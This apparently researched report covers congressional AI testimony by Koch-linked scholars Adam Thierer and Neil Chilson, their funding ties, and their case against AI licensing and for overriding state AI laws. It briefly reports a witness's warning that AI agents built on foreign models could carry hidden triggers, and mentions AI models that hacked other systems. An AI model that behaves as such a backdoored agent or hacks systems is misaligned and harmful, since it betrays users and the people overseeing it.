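# Congressional testimony on AI by Koch-funded scholars, 2023 to 2026

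## Who testified, and how they are connected to Koch funding

Since 2023, two think-tank scholars with ties to the philanthropy of Charles Koch, the billionaire chairman of the industrial company Koch, Inc., have testified repeatedly on artificial intelligence before US congressional committees. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute have asked Congress to rely on existing laws rather than create an agency to license AI systems. They also want federal law to override the AI rules states have been writing.

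In this debate, licensing means requiring developers to get the government's approval before building or releasing an AI system. Generally applicable law covers conduct regardless of the technology used, and includes fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and product liability law. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In 2025, Congress debated one form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

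Witnesses at a congressional hearing file a written statement, give a five-minute oral summary and take questions from members. The majority party picks most of the witnesses and the minority usually picks one, so invitations depend a good deal on which party runs the committee. The witness list for the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) labels only Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution a "minority witness"; the majority chose Thierer, Chilson and the Cato Institute's Jennifer Huddleston. Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023, and eight of the ten hearings in the table below took place there.

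### The witnesses and their hearings

Thierer is a resident senior fellow for technology and innovation at R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington. He joined after twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, also mentioned his recent service on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby.

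Chilson is a lawyer with a master's degree in computer science. According to *About Neil*, the biography he filed for a House hearing on 1 April 2025, he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, in January 2014. He advised Maureen Ohlhausen, its acting chairman, and became its chief technologist. He then ran innovation work at Stand Together, the umbrella body of Koch's network, before moving to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. By March 2024 he was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies.

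Chilson and Thierer also write together. In his most recent statement in the table, Chilson (2026) cited an article they had published two weeks earlier on the government's treatment of the AI company Anthropic.

Chilson's first testimony in the table was to the Senate Rules Committee, when he was still at the Utah centre (*AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023). Thierer's one appearance outside the House was before the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers and was chaired by a Democratic senator, Martin Heinrich (Miller, 2024, *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*). The R Street Institute published Thierer's own account of three hearings over three months in the spring and early summer of 2025. The committee and title for the September 2025 hearing come from Thierer (2025), *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI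 at a Crossroads”*, and those for June 2026 come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026). POPVOX, a site that catalogues congressional witnesses, lists the two subcommittees that heard Chilson in April 2025 but not the hearing titles.

| Date | Witness | Committee | Hearing title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Chilson | Senate Rules and Administration | AI and the Future of Our Elections | AI in political advertising |
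| 21 March 2024 | Thierer and Chilson | House Oversight, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation | White House Overreach on AI | The Biden administration's AI policy |
| 4 June 2024 | Thierer | Joint Economic Committee | Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance | Growth and better government |
| 1 and 2 April 2025 | Chilson | House Oversight, Subcommittee on Economic Growth, Energy Policy, and Regulatory Affairs; House Judiciary, Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust | Two hearings, untitled in POPVOX's list | AI policy |
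| 8 April 2025 | Thierer | House Science, Space, and Technology, Subcommittee on Research and Technology | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Competition with China |
| 21 May 2025 | Thierer | House Energy and Commerce, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership | European and state AI rules |
| 5 June 2025 | Thierer | House Oversight and Government Reform | The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence | Government's own use of AI |
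| 18 September 2025 | Thierer | House Judiciary, Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet | AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication? | A national framework against state laws |
| 30 June 2026 | Chilson | House Energy and Commerce, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | American Global Competitiveness at 250: Legislative Proposals to Secure U.S. Technology Leadership | Ten bills on AI, robotics, chips and other technology |

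### Following the money

Both men are Koch-funded scholars in the sense that each works or recently worked for an organisation with documented funding from the Charles Koch Foundation or the related Stand Together groups. The term does not mean that Koch paid for their testimony.

The Charles Koch Foundation is the easiest of these bodies to follow, because a private foundation must publish its grants every year. Charles Koch chairs it. The foundation held about $759 million at the end of 2024 and gave away $64 million that year, most of it to universities. The figures below come from its *Form 990-PF* filings for 2022, 2023 and 2024. "None" means the foundation reported no grant to a body of that name.

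| Recipient | Connection | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Thierer's employer | $7,117 | None | None |
| Mercatus Center | Thierer's former employer | None | None | None |
| George Mason University Foundation | Raises money for Mercatus's host university | $2,299,072 | $17,423,626 | $23,675,637 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Chilson's former employer | $625,000 | $1,200,000 | $500,000 |
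| Utah State University | The centre's host university | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Abundance Institute | Chilson's employer | None | None | None |

Chilson has the strongest link to Koch funding in the table. The foundation gave the Center for Growth and Opportunity $1.2 million in the year he testified to the Senate as a fellow there. The $2.5 million a year to Utah State University is a separate grant, and the foundation did not report how much of it, if any, went to the centre.

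Thierer's link to Koch funding is weaker. The foundation labelled its $7,117 to R Street "educational programs", and such a small, uneven sum looks more like the cost of a particular programme than support for a policy team. A sister body, the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, gave more. Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists $100,000 to R Street in 2024 for general operating support. Even that is small next to R Street's other income. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a similar profile, lists $28.3 million in grants from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025, about a quarter of it ($7.1 million) from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. If Thierer is to be labelled by donor, "Hewlett-funded" is more accurate than "Koch-funded".

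Mercatus, by contrast, has a real connection to Koch funding. The news site DeSmog reports, in an article discussed below, that the centre has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. It is harder to establish how much Mercatus has received recently, because the foundation's grants to George Mason go to the university's fundraising arm, labelled "general operating support", with no share marked for Mercatus. Thierer was also working elsewhere by the time of most of the 2024 hearings and grants.

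Stand Together Trust is the biggest grantmaker of the group. When it announced its name change, it said it had taken over the grantmaking of the Charles Koch Institute, and its *Why we exist* calls Koch its founder. Its *Form 990* (2025) puts its 2024 grants at $132 million, twice the Charles Koch Foundation's total. Grantable's *Charles Koch Charitable Fund* shows that fund giving the Trust $63 million in the same year. Koch's son Chase sits on the boards of both the Trust and the foundation, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* and the foundation's own return. These totals and board seats do not show whether the Trust has paid anything to R Street, Mercatus or the Abundance Institute, and that remains an open question. It matters most for the Abundance Institute, since no other Koch grant to it is on record. Chilson meets the definition through his previous jobs.

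"Koch money" is a loose term for Stand Together's spending. According to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, hundreds of other donors each give the network at least $100,000 a year.

### Other witnesses, and one who does not belong

Like Thierer and Chilson, other witnesses worked for groups that had taken Koch grants. The Charles Koch Foundation gave Cato $34,285 in 2022, so all three of the majority's witnesses in March 2024 fit the definition of Koch-funded. The foundation also gave $23,038 that year to TechFreedom, a technology policy group. TechFreedom's free speech counsel, Ari Cohn, testified alongside Chilson in the Senate in 2023. Stand Together's chamber of commerce gave TechFreedom another $40,000 in 2023.

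Taken literally, the definition covers more people than is useful. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law testified with Thierer in September 2025, and the foundation had given the University of Texas at Austin $1 million the year before. The foundation also gave to Harvard, Stanford and dozens of other universities. A grant to a university that large is very little evidence about any one person who works there.

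Neil Richards of Washington University, who argued against Thierer at the same hearing, does not count as Koch-funded. The House Judiciary Committee lists him as "Koch Distinguished Professor in Law", but Koch is a common surname, and the title alone does not tie the chair to Charles Koch. The foundation reported no grant to Washington University in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

### What witnesses must disclose

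Members of Congress learn little of this from official forms. Under the House's "Truth in Testimony" rule, a witness from outside government must file a curriculum vitae and disclose recent federal grants or contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. The witness must also disclose any role as a director, officer or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The rule does not cover private American donors, so a scholar could properly omit a family that provided their think tank's whole budget.

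A witness's CV can fill part of the gap. In the biography he gave the House, Chilson listed Stand Together as a former employer and described it as a "major philanthropic community", but did not mention Koch. His Senate statement, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (Chilson, 2023), included the standard notice that the views were his own and not necessarily those of his centre or its university.

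### What the funding can show

Critics see a coordinated campaign. Geoff Dembicki's DeSmog article *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* describes how Americans for Prosperity, the political group that Koch created, pressed the Trump administration in 2025 to remove rules on AI and on the energy supply for data centres. Koch, Inc. builds data centres, and Dembicki argues that the agenda could also benefit its oil and gas business. He also reports that Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, had been a fellow at Mercatus and later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, which Stand Together Trust supports.

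Congress heard from the same group. Chilson testified before the Senate Rules Committee and criticised a bill on AI in elections. Less than eight months later, Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024), in *Testimony*, wrote to the committee on behalf of Americans for Prosperity to object to three other bills on the subject.

This is decent evidence that organisations in the network want similar things from government, but much weaker evidence about why Thierer and Chilson hold their views. Dembicki mentions neither man. The stated purposes of the grants to their employers are no more specific than "general operating support" or "educational programs", and no filing or hearing record cited above shows a donor commissioning or approving a statement.

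Donors may well seek out scholars who already agree with them, rather than change scholars' views by funding them. Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation*, a book-length case for letting inventors proceed without prior approval, in 2014, long before either of the R Street grants. But he wrote it at Mercatus, which also had Koch money, so the dates are weaker evidence that his views came before the funding. The evidence is clearer for Chilson, who spent years at the FTC before he joined Stand Together. In his Senate statement, he relies on the FTC's practice of judging deception by its effect on consumers, whatever tool the deceiver used.

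Donors can influence congressional testimony without changing scholars' views or suggesting what they say, because funding helps determine which scholars have time to testify. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2024), which went to the Joint Economic Committee, is 25 pages long, and someone has to pay for the time it takes to write it.

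## The case against an AI licensing agency and for existing law

Thierer and Chilson begin their case against licensing with the 1990s, when the United States let internet companies launch without government permission and dealt with problems as they came up. They argue that this approach is why the country ended up with most of the world's biggest technology companies.

### Lessons from the 1990s internet

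Thierer (2024) made this argument at the March 2024 hearing on President Biden's executive order on AI. He told the subcommittee that Congress and the Clinton administration had turned away from the regulatory models of the analogue era and let digital services be "born free". The government had dealt with problems by bringing companies and other interested groups together to negotiate standards, and by regulating flexibly. As evidence that this worked, he said that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American, while it was "difficult to name any from Europe". The gap between the United States and Europe is real, but he exaggerated it, since the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the German software company SAP were both in the top 25 at the time.

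Thierer thought Biden's order broke with this tradition. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the 1950s, to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests, but it did not require anyone to get a licence. Thierer objected that Congress wrote that law to encourage production, not to restrain it, which is a reasonable complaint about the legal basis. He also said the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", a description that fits a licensing requirement much better than a duty to report.

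Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar drew a different lesson from the same history. At Thierer's June 2024 hearing, she said Congress had failed to put guardrails on technology companies and that there were now "all kinds of issues with privacy" (transcript in Joint Economic Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, 2024). A count of large companies does not include these privacy problems.

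### What licensing might cost

Thierer told the Joint Economic Committee that he had "no problem" with existing licensing in particular fields, such as medicine, drones and driverless cars, but that he opposed "an overarching new licensing regime for all things AI". In his written statement for the same hearing, Thierer (2024) asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes.

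His main worry is that licensing would delay AI's benefits. In June 2024 he said AI might make government cheaper, and gave the example of Ohio, which had used an AI tool to help cut 2.2 million words of outdated rules. He returned to government use of AI at a hearing a year later. He also told the committee that heart disease kills 800,000 Americans a year, cancer kills 600,000, and about 100 people die on the roads every day. If AI could prevent even a small share of those deaths, a year spent waiting for a permit would mean many more people died, and nobody could identify which deaths the delay had caused.

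This is probably the best argument against licensing, but Thierer's examples, medicine and driverless cars, don't fit it very well. He accepts licensing in both fields, and a general AI licence would add to the delay there only when a product depended on a model still waiting for approval.

He also argued that licensing protects big companies from small ones. He said Europe meant its technology rules to keep markets competitive, but only a handful of large companies can afford to comply with them. A Democrat on the committee gave the argument some support, recounting a call in which Tom Wheeler, a former Democratic chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that licensing AI would lock in the incumbents' advantage. The transcript attributes this remark to Senator Heinrich of New Mexico, but the speaker goes on to discuss Virginia's state motto and was more likely Representative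 Don Beyer of Virginia.

Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, made the same point to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 2 April 2025. He drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Even without such lobbying, Chilson said, compliance costs burden start-ups more than large firms. He saw this as a threat to a market that was already competitive. Eleven developers had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, the biggest cloud provider had only about 30% of its market, and investors had put $131.5 billion into AI start-ups that year. He especially wanted to protect open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that others can run and adapt them.

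These figures describe the AI industry as a whole better than they describe its frontier. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as American labs with a clear lead. A licence for only the most capable models would fall mainly on companies that can easily pay for it. Start-ups that build products on top of those models would not need one. Chilson's point would still hold for a newcomer trying to catch the leaders, or for anyone who wanted to give away a very powerful model. So a lot depends on where Congress sets the threshold, which an argument against licensing "all things AI" doesn't settle.

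### How existing law would handle a biased hiring tool

Thierer put his clearest statement of the existing-law argument in a footnote. In March 2024 he wrote that agencies could already use product recalls, the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and civil rights law. He noted that the federal government had 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments, and said Congress should give them a chance before adding another bureaucracy. He added that courts could use the common law, which judges make through cases, to handle risks that nobody foresaw. He also wanted regulators to judge AI systems by their results rather than their inner workings.

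An employer might use software to rank job applicants, and the software might reject Black applicants far more often than white ones. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees. A rejected applicant starts by filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), usually within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC can investigate and can sue a private employer, and if it doesn't sue, the applicant can.

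The applicant could try to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, which is hard when a machine did the sorting. The other way is a claim of "disparate impact", which does not require intent. It goes in steps:

1. The applicant shows, usually with statistics, that a particular hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
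3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts can't be separated, so nobody has to explain how the algorithm works. Congress wrote this rule without modern AI in mind, but it is very close to what Thierer means by regulating results. The argument for relying on existing law is therefore strong for this kind of harm.

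Existing law protects rejected job applicants less in practice than on paper. An applicant usually sees only the rejection, while the employer and the software vendor hold the statistics that could show bias. New York City has tried to fix this by requiring employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but that is the kind of new AI rule Thierer wants to limit. Suing the vendor is also harder than suing the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job-seeker sued a company whose software screened applicants for many employers, and a federal judge in California did not accept until July 2024 that the company might be liable as the employers' agent.

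Existing law can replace a new agency only if existing agencies are willing to enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves applicants to bring more of them on their own. Thierer's position is also a little awkward here. He relies on civil rights law and the Federal Trade Commission, yet he criticised Biden's order for telling agencies to fight "algorithmic discrimination" and pushing the commission to police AI more aggressively. He had a coherent reason, which was his fear that agencies would build a new regulatory regime without authority from Congress.

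Thierer allows that existing law may have gaps. In June 2024 he proposed that every department review how its rules apply to AI, so that Congress could fill any gaps with "targeted remedies". The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, a summary of his April 2025 appearance, lists money and training for agencies among his recommendations.

### Harms that existing law reaches too late

In the hiring case, the victim knows she was turned down, the defendant can be found, and money can partly repair the harm. None of this may be true of the worst risks from AI. Suppose a model helps a criminal gang break into hospital computers across the country. The gang may be abroad and out of reach, and patients may never learn that an AI system was involved. If they sue the developer, they must show that its carelessness caused the attack, and the damages could be more than the company is worth. The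 threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it stands to lose, and a court judgment is a poor remedy for deaths on a large scale.

Chilson's other proposals make this problem worse. In April 2025 Chilson asked Congress to limit the liability of general-purpose AI developers when other people misuse their models, and to create safe harbours for companies that follow minimal practices. There is a decent case for this, since a developer can't foresee everything that millions of users will do, and people don't expect toolmakers to pay for burglaries committed with their tools. But it weakens the lawsuits that are supposed to make licensing unnecessary. If a model that needed no approval before release had helped the hospital hackers, its developer might owe nothing.

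At Thierer's September 2025 hearing, Democratic Representative Hank Johnson called the common law a "floor" that protects people even when no statute covers a new technology (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026). Thierer would presumably agree, but Johnson objected that a ban on state AI laws could remove that floor.

Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, was the June 2024 witness who argued most directly for new rules. She spoke mainly about AI education, but she also told the Joint Economic Committee that regulation builds trust because it sets expectations and consequences for everyone. She admitted that some companies would ignore the rules and pay the fines. Any system of after-the-fact penalties has this problem, including the one Thierer prefers.

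Thierer replied that regulators should wait for evidence. He called it a "fool's errand" to make developers explain a model's inner workings before release, and said regulators should ask whether it worked as advertised and whether it actually hurt anyone. Testimony from Jennifer Gaudioso of Sandia National Laboratories partly supports him. She said research on what makes a model trustworthy was still in its early stages. An agency can't run a sensible licensing system if nobody knows what to test for. Still, asking whether a model hurt anyone is a good test only if society can absorb the first injury. Thierer warns against policy based on worst cases, but otherwise doesn't really address injuries that society couldn't absorb.

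It was easier to call those cases hypothetical in 2024. By August 2026, the Center for American Progress could point to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and several recently disclosed incidents in which AI models had hacked other systems.

### Europe as a warning

Thierer told the Joint Economic Committee that when he asks audiences to name the leading digital company based in the European Union, they are usually silent, which he said "has everything to do with getting policy wrong". In May 2025 he added that European rules were also reaching American companies through the "Brussels Effect".

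The comparison doesn't separate the effect of regulation from other differences between Europe and the United States. The EU alone has 24 official languages, and Europe has separate national markets and much less venture capital. Some of the American giants also owe little to the policy Thierer praises, because they predate it. Microsoft was founded in 1975 and Apple in 1976.

The timing also weakens the European example. The EU's general data protection law took effect in 2018 and its AI Act became law in 2024, long after Google, Amazon and Facebook had become dominant. Europe did have stricter privacy rules than America in the 1990s, which may have held some companies back, but it did not license internet companies. Since 2000 the EU's E-Commerce Directive has barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. European start-ups could launch without permission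 and still mostly failed to become giants. So Europe may show that heavy regulation hurts, but it is weak evidence about licensing.

### Competition with China

"If fear-based policies impede America's AI development and diffusion, then China wins," Thierer wrote in June 2024. He said American developers were "still in the lead" at the time. He also made the moral argument that whichever country leads in AI will spread its values, and pointed out that China would censor the hearing because he had mentioned Tiananmen Square.

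On 8 April 2025, he testified about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had startled American investors and politicians that January. Asked whether China had already moved ahead, he said America's lead had shrunk rapidly since ChatGPT's release, according to the R Street Institute. His recommendations included a national framework to override or pause state AI rules, more energy, more skilled immigrants and support for open-source AI.

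China's progress fits his warning about complacency better than his warning about regulation. The United States had no AI licensing agency in those ten months, and Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. That is much closer to licensing than anything in American law at the time. The Chinese rules are largely about political control, and Chinese developers might have moved even faster without them. But they caught up a good deal under rules that, by Thierer's account, should have held them back. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States could likewise regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

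Another witness at the DeepSeek hearing, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that American organisations might rely on AI agents built on Chinese models. Such agents could behave normally until a hidden condition triggered them. This risk is a good reason to want strong American alternatives, especially open ones. Chilson's testimony on 30 June 2026 was partly about how to get them. One bill before the subcommittee, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, directs the Commerce Department to support American open models.

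The bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Gabe Evans, asked how China had pulled ahead in open-source AI. Chilson replied that China had "no alternative" because its companies could not keep up with the best American models, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026). Those American models are closed, and Broadband Breakfast's *Technology Experts Urge Congress to Secure U.S. Dominance in Technology* (2026) reports that he also said start-ups and the public could not readily access them. He may have been too confident that Chinese companies could not keep up, since the endnotes to his own statement cite a *New York Times* article from five days earlier headlined "Chinese A.I. Models Close the Gap With Anthropic and OpenAI".

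Schakowsky (2026), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought the hearing had missed the real problem. She blamed the Trump administration for slashing research funding and driving scientists away, and said, "We cannot compete with China by cutting investments in science and innovation." Thierer would agree with her at least about talent, since he told the DeepSeek hearing that he wanted the brightest Chinese students to stay in America.

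### The Anthropic export controls

The idea of licensing unexpectedly returned in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the head of Trump's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Just Security. The White House backed away from this. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing instead and included a clause saying it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

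Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a special licence to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, the day Chilson testified about American competitiveness.

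Chilson and Thierer (2026) published *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* two days after the order. They had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had just called for governments to block dangerous models and which they accused of whipping up panic about AI. But they thought the government's action was worse than a formal licensing system, because a few officials had taken away a product used by millions without publishing their reasons. No other company could tell what might bring the same treatment, and they expected developers to slow their releases as a result.

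They were right about the process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the regulations as a "strained fit". CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, reports that the White House called the controls "a last resort".

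They also seem to have been right about the effect on other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely only after the administration approved this in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. The libertarian Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and agrees that it is worse than formal licensing.

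The essay is less convincing about Anthropic's motives. Chilson and Thierer suggest that the shutdown may have helped the company by setting a precedent for licensing. If a rule that protects Anthropic and an order that shuts down its best products both count as regulatory capture, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

The episode also complicates the argument the two men had been making to Congress. The Commerce Department could block a model under existing export control law, so refusing to create a new agency did not protect developers from licensing. Officials can use existing powers just as heavy-handedly as new ones, and they may face fewer rules when they stretch them. Rasser blames the lack of a trusted process for testing models and the lack of milder remedies when a test finds a problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right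 Map for AI Oversight* notes that the June order provides for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory review could use.

In their essay, Chilson and Thierer now also ask Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", run by civilians under clear standards and transparent procedures. This goes further than telling agencies to use existing laws, though it fits Thierer's older call for a national framework. They don't say what the standards would be, or whether anyone could stop a release that failed to meet them. If someone could, the framework would closely resemble a licence for the most powerful models, but without that power the government would probably use export controls again the next time a model alarmed officials.

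Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Some bills go further and would require approval before release. The administration finished its "voluntary" testing framework in August and kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered.

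## The case for overriding state AI laws

Thierer's national framework began as a proposal for a moratorium on new AI rules. In April, Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, told a House working group that Congress would ideally override all state barriers to AI. But he thought deciding which state laws to override would be legally hard and politically contentious, and he wasn't sure Congress could agree on a federal policy. With a moratorium, Congress could stop new rules first and work out the policy later.

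Thierer's version of the moratorium would have applied to new federal and state rules but left existing laws alone. The ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put in their budget bill that May would have left Congress and federal agencies free to regulate, but stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. Keesing and Sunderland (2025), in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction*, wrote that it would wipe out hundreds of state laws, including some on chatbots aimed at children and scams against the elderly. Thierer endorsed the House version anyway in his testimony on 21 May, saying that American developers were caught between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state rules.

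The Senate removed the moratorium in July. At the September hearing, Thierer (2025) said Congress could try again or override particular kinds of state law. He would have Congress start with state rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He argued that such rules affect people far outside the state, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information to write them well. Under his plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would oversee these models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress would then override state laws that make companies audit AI systems for bias or assess their impact in advance. For everything else, NIST and CAISI would run a permanent working group, which could, for example, agree on common definitions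 for state child-safety laws.

States would keep their civil rights, consumer protection, fraud and competition laws, and could still decide how their own police, schools and election officials use AI. Thierer said Congress could also consider "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements, but he didn't make them a condition of the override.

The September plan was a clear improvement on the moratorium. In May, Thierer had cited the House's bipartisan AI task force as proof that Congress could make AI policy. At the same hearing, according to the transcript, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, argued against the moratorium by pointing out that the task force had told Congress to be precise about what any preemption covered. Thierer's list comes much closer to following that advice than the moratorium did.

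### The precedents from the 1990s

Thierer wanted Congress to "work the same magic" for AI as it had for the internet, and he cited two laws. One, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, barred states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, where many states had protected local monopolies. States could keep protecting consumers, public safety and service quality, as long as they treated competitors alike. The act also added extensive federal regulation. Established phone companies had to let rivals connect to their networks and lease parts of them, on terms that state regulators helped settle.

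Section 230 did more for internet companies than any other part of the 1996 Act. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state law, including much common law. That makes it a closer precedent for AI than the telephone rules, but it fits awkwardly with Thierer's promise that people harmed by AI could still sue.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was much narrower. StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* describes it as a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access or online sales. That description is slightly too broad, because states could still charge ordinary sales tax online as long as they didn't tax the same sale twice or single out online trade. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016, but the ban only ever limited states' power to tax. While it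 was in force, California passed the country's first data-breach notification law in 2002 and a law requiring websites to post privacy policies in 2003.

Thierer's other examples give his case mixed support. In May he cited a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, but that law held back federal passenger-safety rules rather than state laws, and rocket companies still needed a federal launch licence. In September he said nobody would want 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration. That's true, but both agencies are the kind of federal gatekeeper he doesn't want for AI, since the FDA approves drugs before companies can sell them and the FAA certifies aircraft before they can fly.

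Thierer has precedents for overriding state law without replacing it, though Neil Richards, the law professor who opposed him at the September hearing, said he couldn't think of one. The internet tax ban fits, since Congress did not create a federal internet tax instead. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Thierer cited in a footnote, is a better precedent. Congress phased out federal control of air fares and barred states from setting fares themselves. But it kept the federal safety regulator, and most of the argument over frontier models is about safety.

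### How much of a patchwork was there?

Thierer's main evidence was the number of state bills. In April he counted more than 900 introduced by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and by 21 May there were over 1,000. In September he said more than 1,000 were "pending", although most state legislatures had already finished for the year. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, went further and said all 50 states had "implemented some form of AI regulation". All 50 had considered AI bills that year, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures passed by the summer, in 38 states.

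Most of these had little to do with how companies build AI models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the May hearing that about half of the proposed state laws concerned deepfakes. In September, Democratic Representative Deborah Ross gave examples of laws states had already passed. Alabama had extended its law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, Nevada had banned the use of AI to provide mental health care, and New Hampshire had banned deepfakes of candidates in political messages. None of these three laws requires developers to train their models differently.

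No state had a general safety law for frontier models in force at the time of the September hearing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed such a bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, eleven days after the hearing. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Frontier model safety was the subject Thierer most wanted to take away from the states, and at the end of 2025 the patchwork of laws on it consisted largely of similar laws in two big states. He could fairly reply that Congress should act before many more states pass their own.

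He had a better case against bias laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024 and then delayed. These laws depend on terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decision", which states' bills define differently. They also apply to many ordinary businesses that use AI in decisions about jobs or loans.

Small firms would feel this most. Kevin Frazier, who testified alongside Thierer in September, cited research by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, which found that changing a privacy policy could cost a start-up $6,000 in legal fees, out of a monthly budget of about $55,000. That is a lot for a small company, but the figure is for privacy rules and is weak evidence of what frontier-model laws would cost. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The cost to small firms is a good reason to simplify bias laws, but it does little to justify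 making frontier models the top priority.

Thierer also quoted three Democratic governors. Colorado's Jared Polis supports his case most strongly, since Polis asked Congress to override his own state's law and backed a moratorium. Connecticut's Ned Lamont worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and New York's Kathy Hochul said it was hard when every state had different rules. In the remarks Thierer quoted, neither Lamont nor Hochul asked Congress to stop states from regulating, and Hochul later signed New York's law. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the moratorium.

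### One model and two lists of tests

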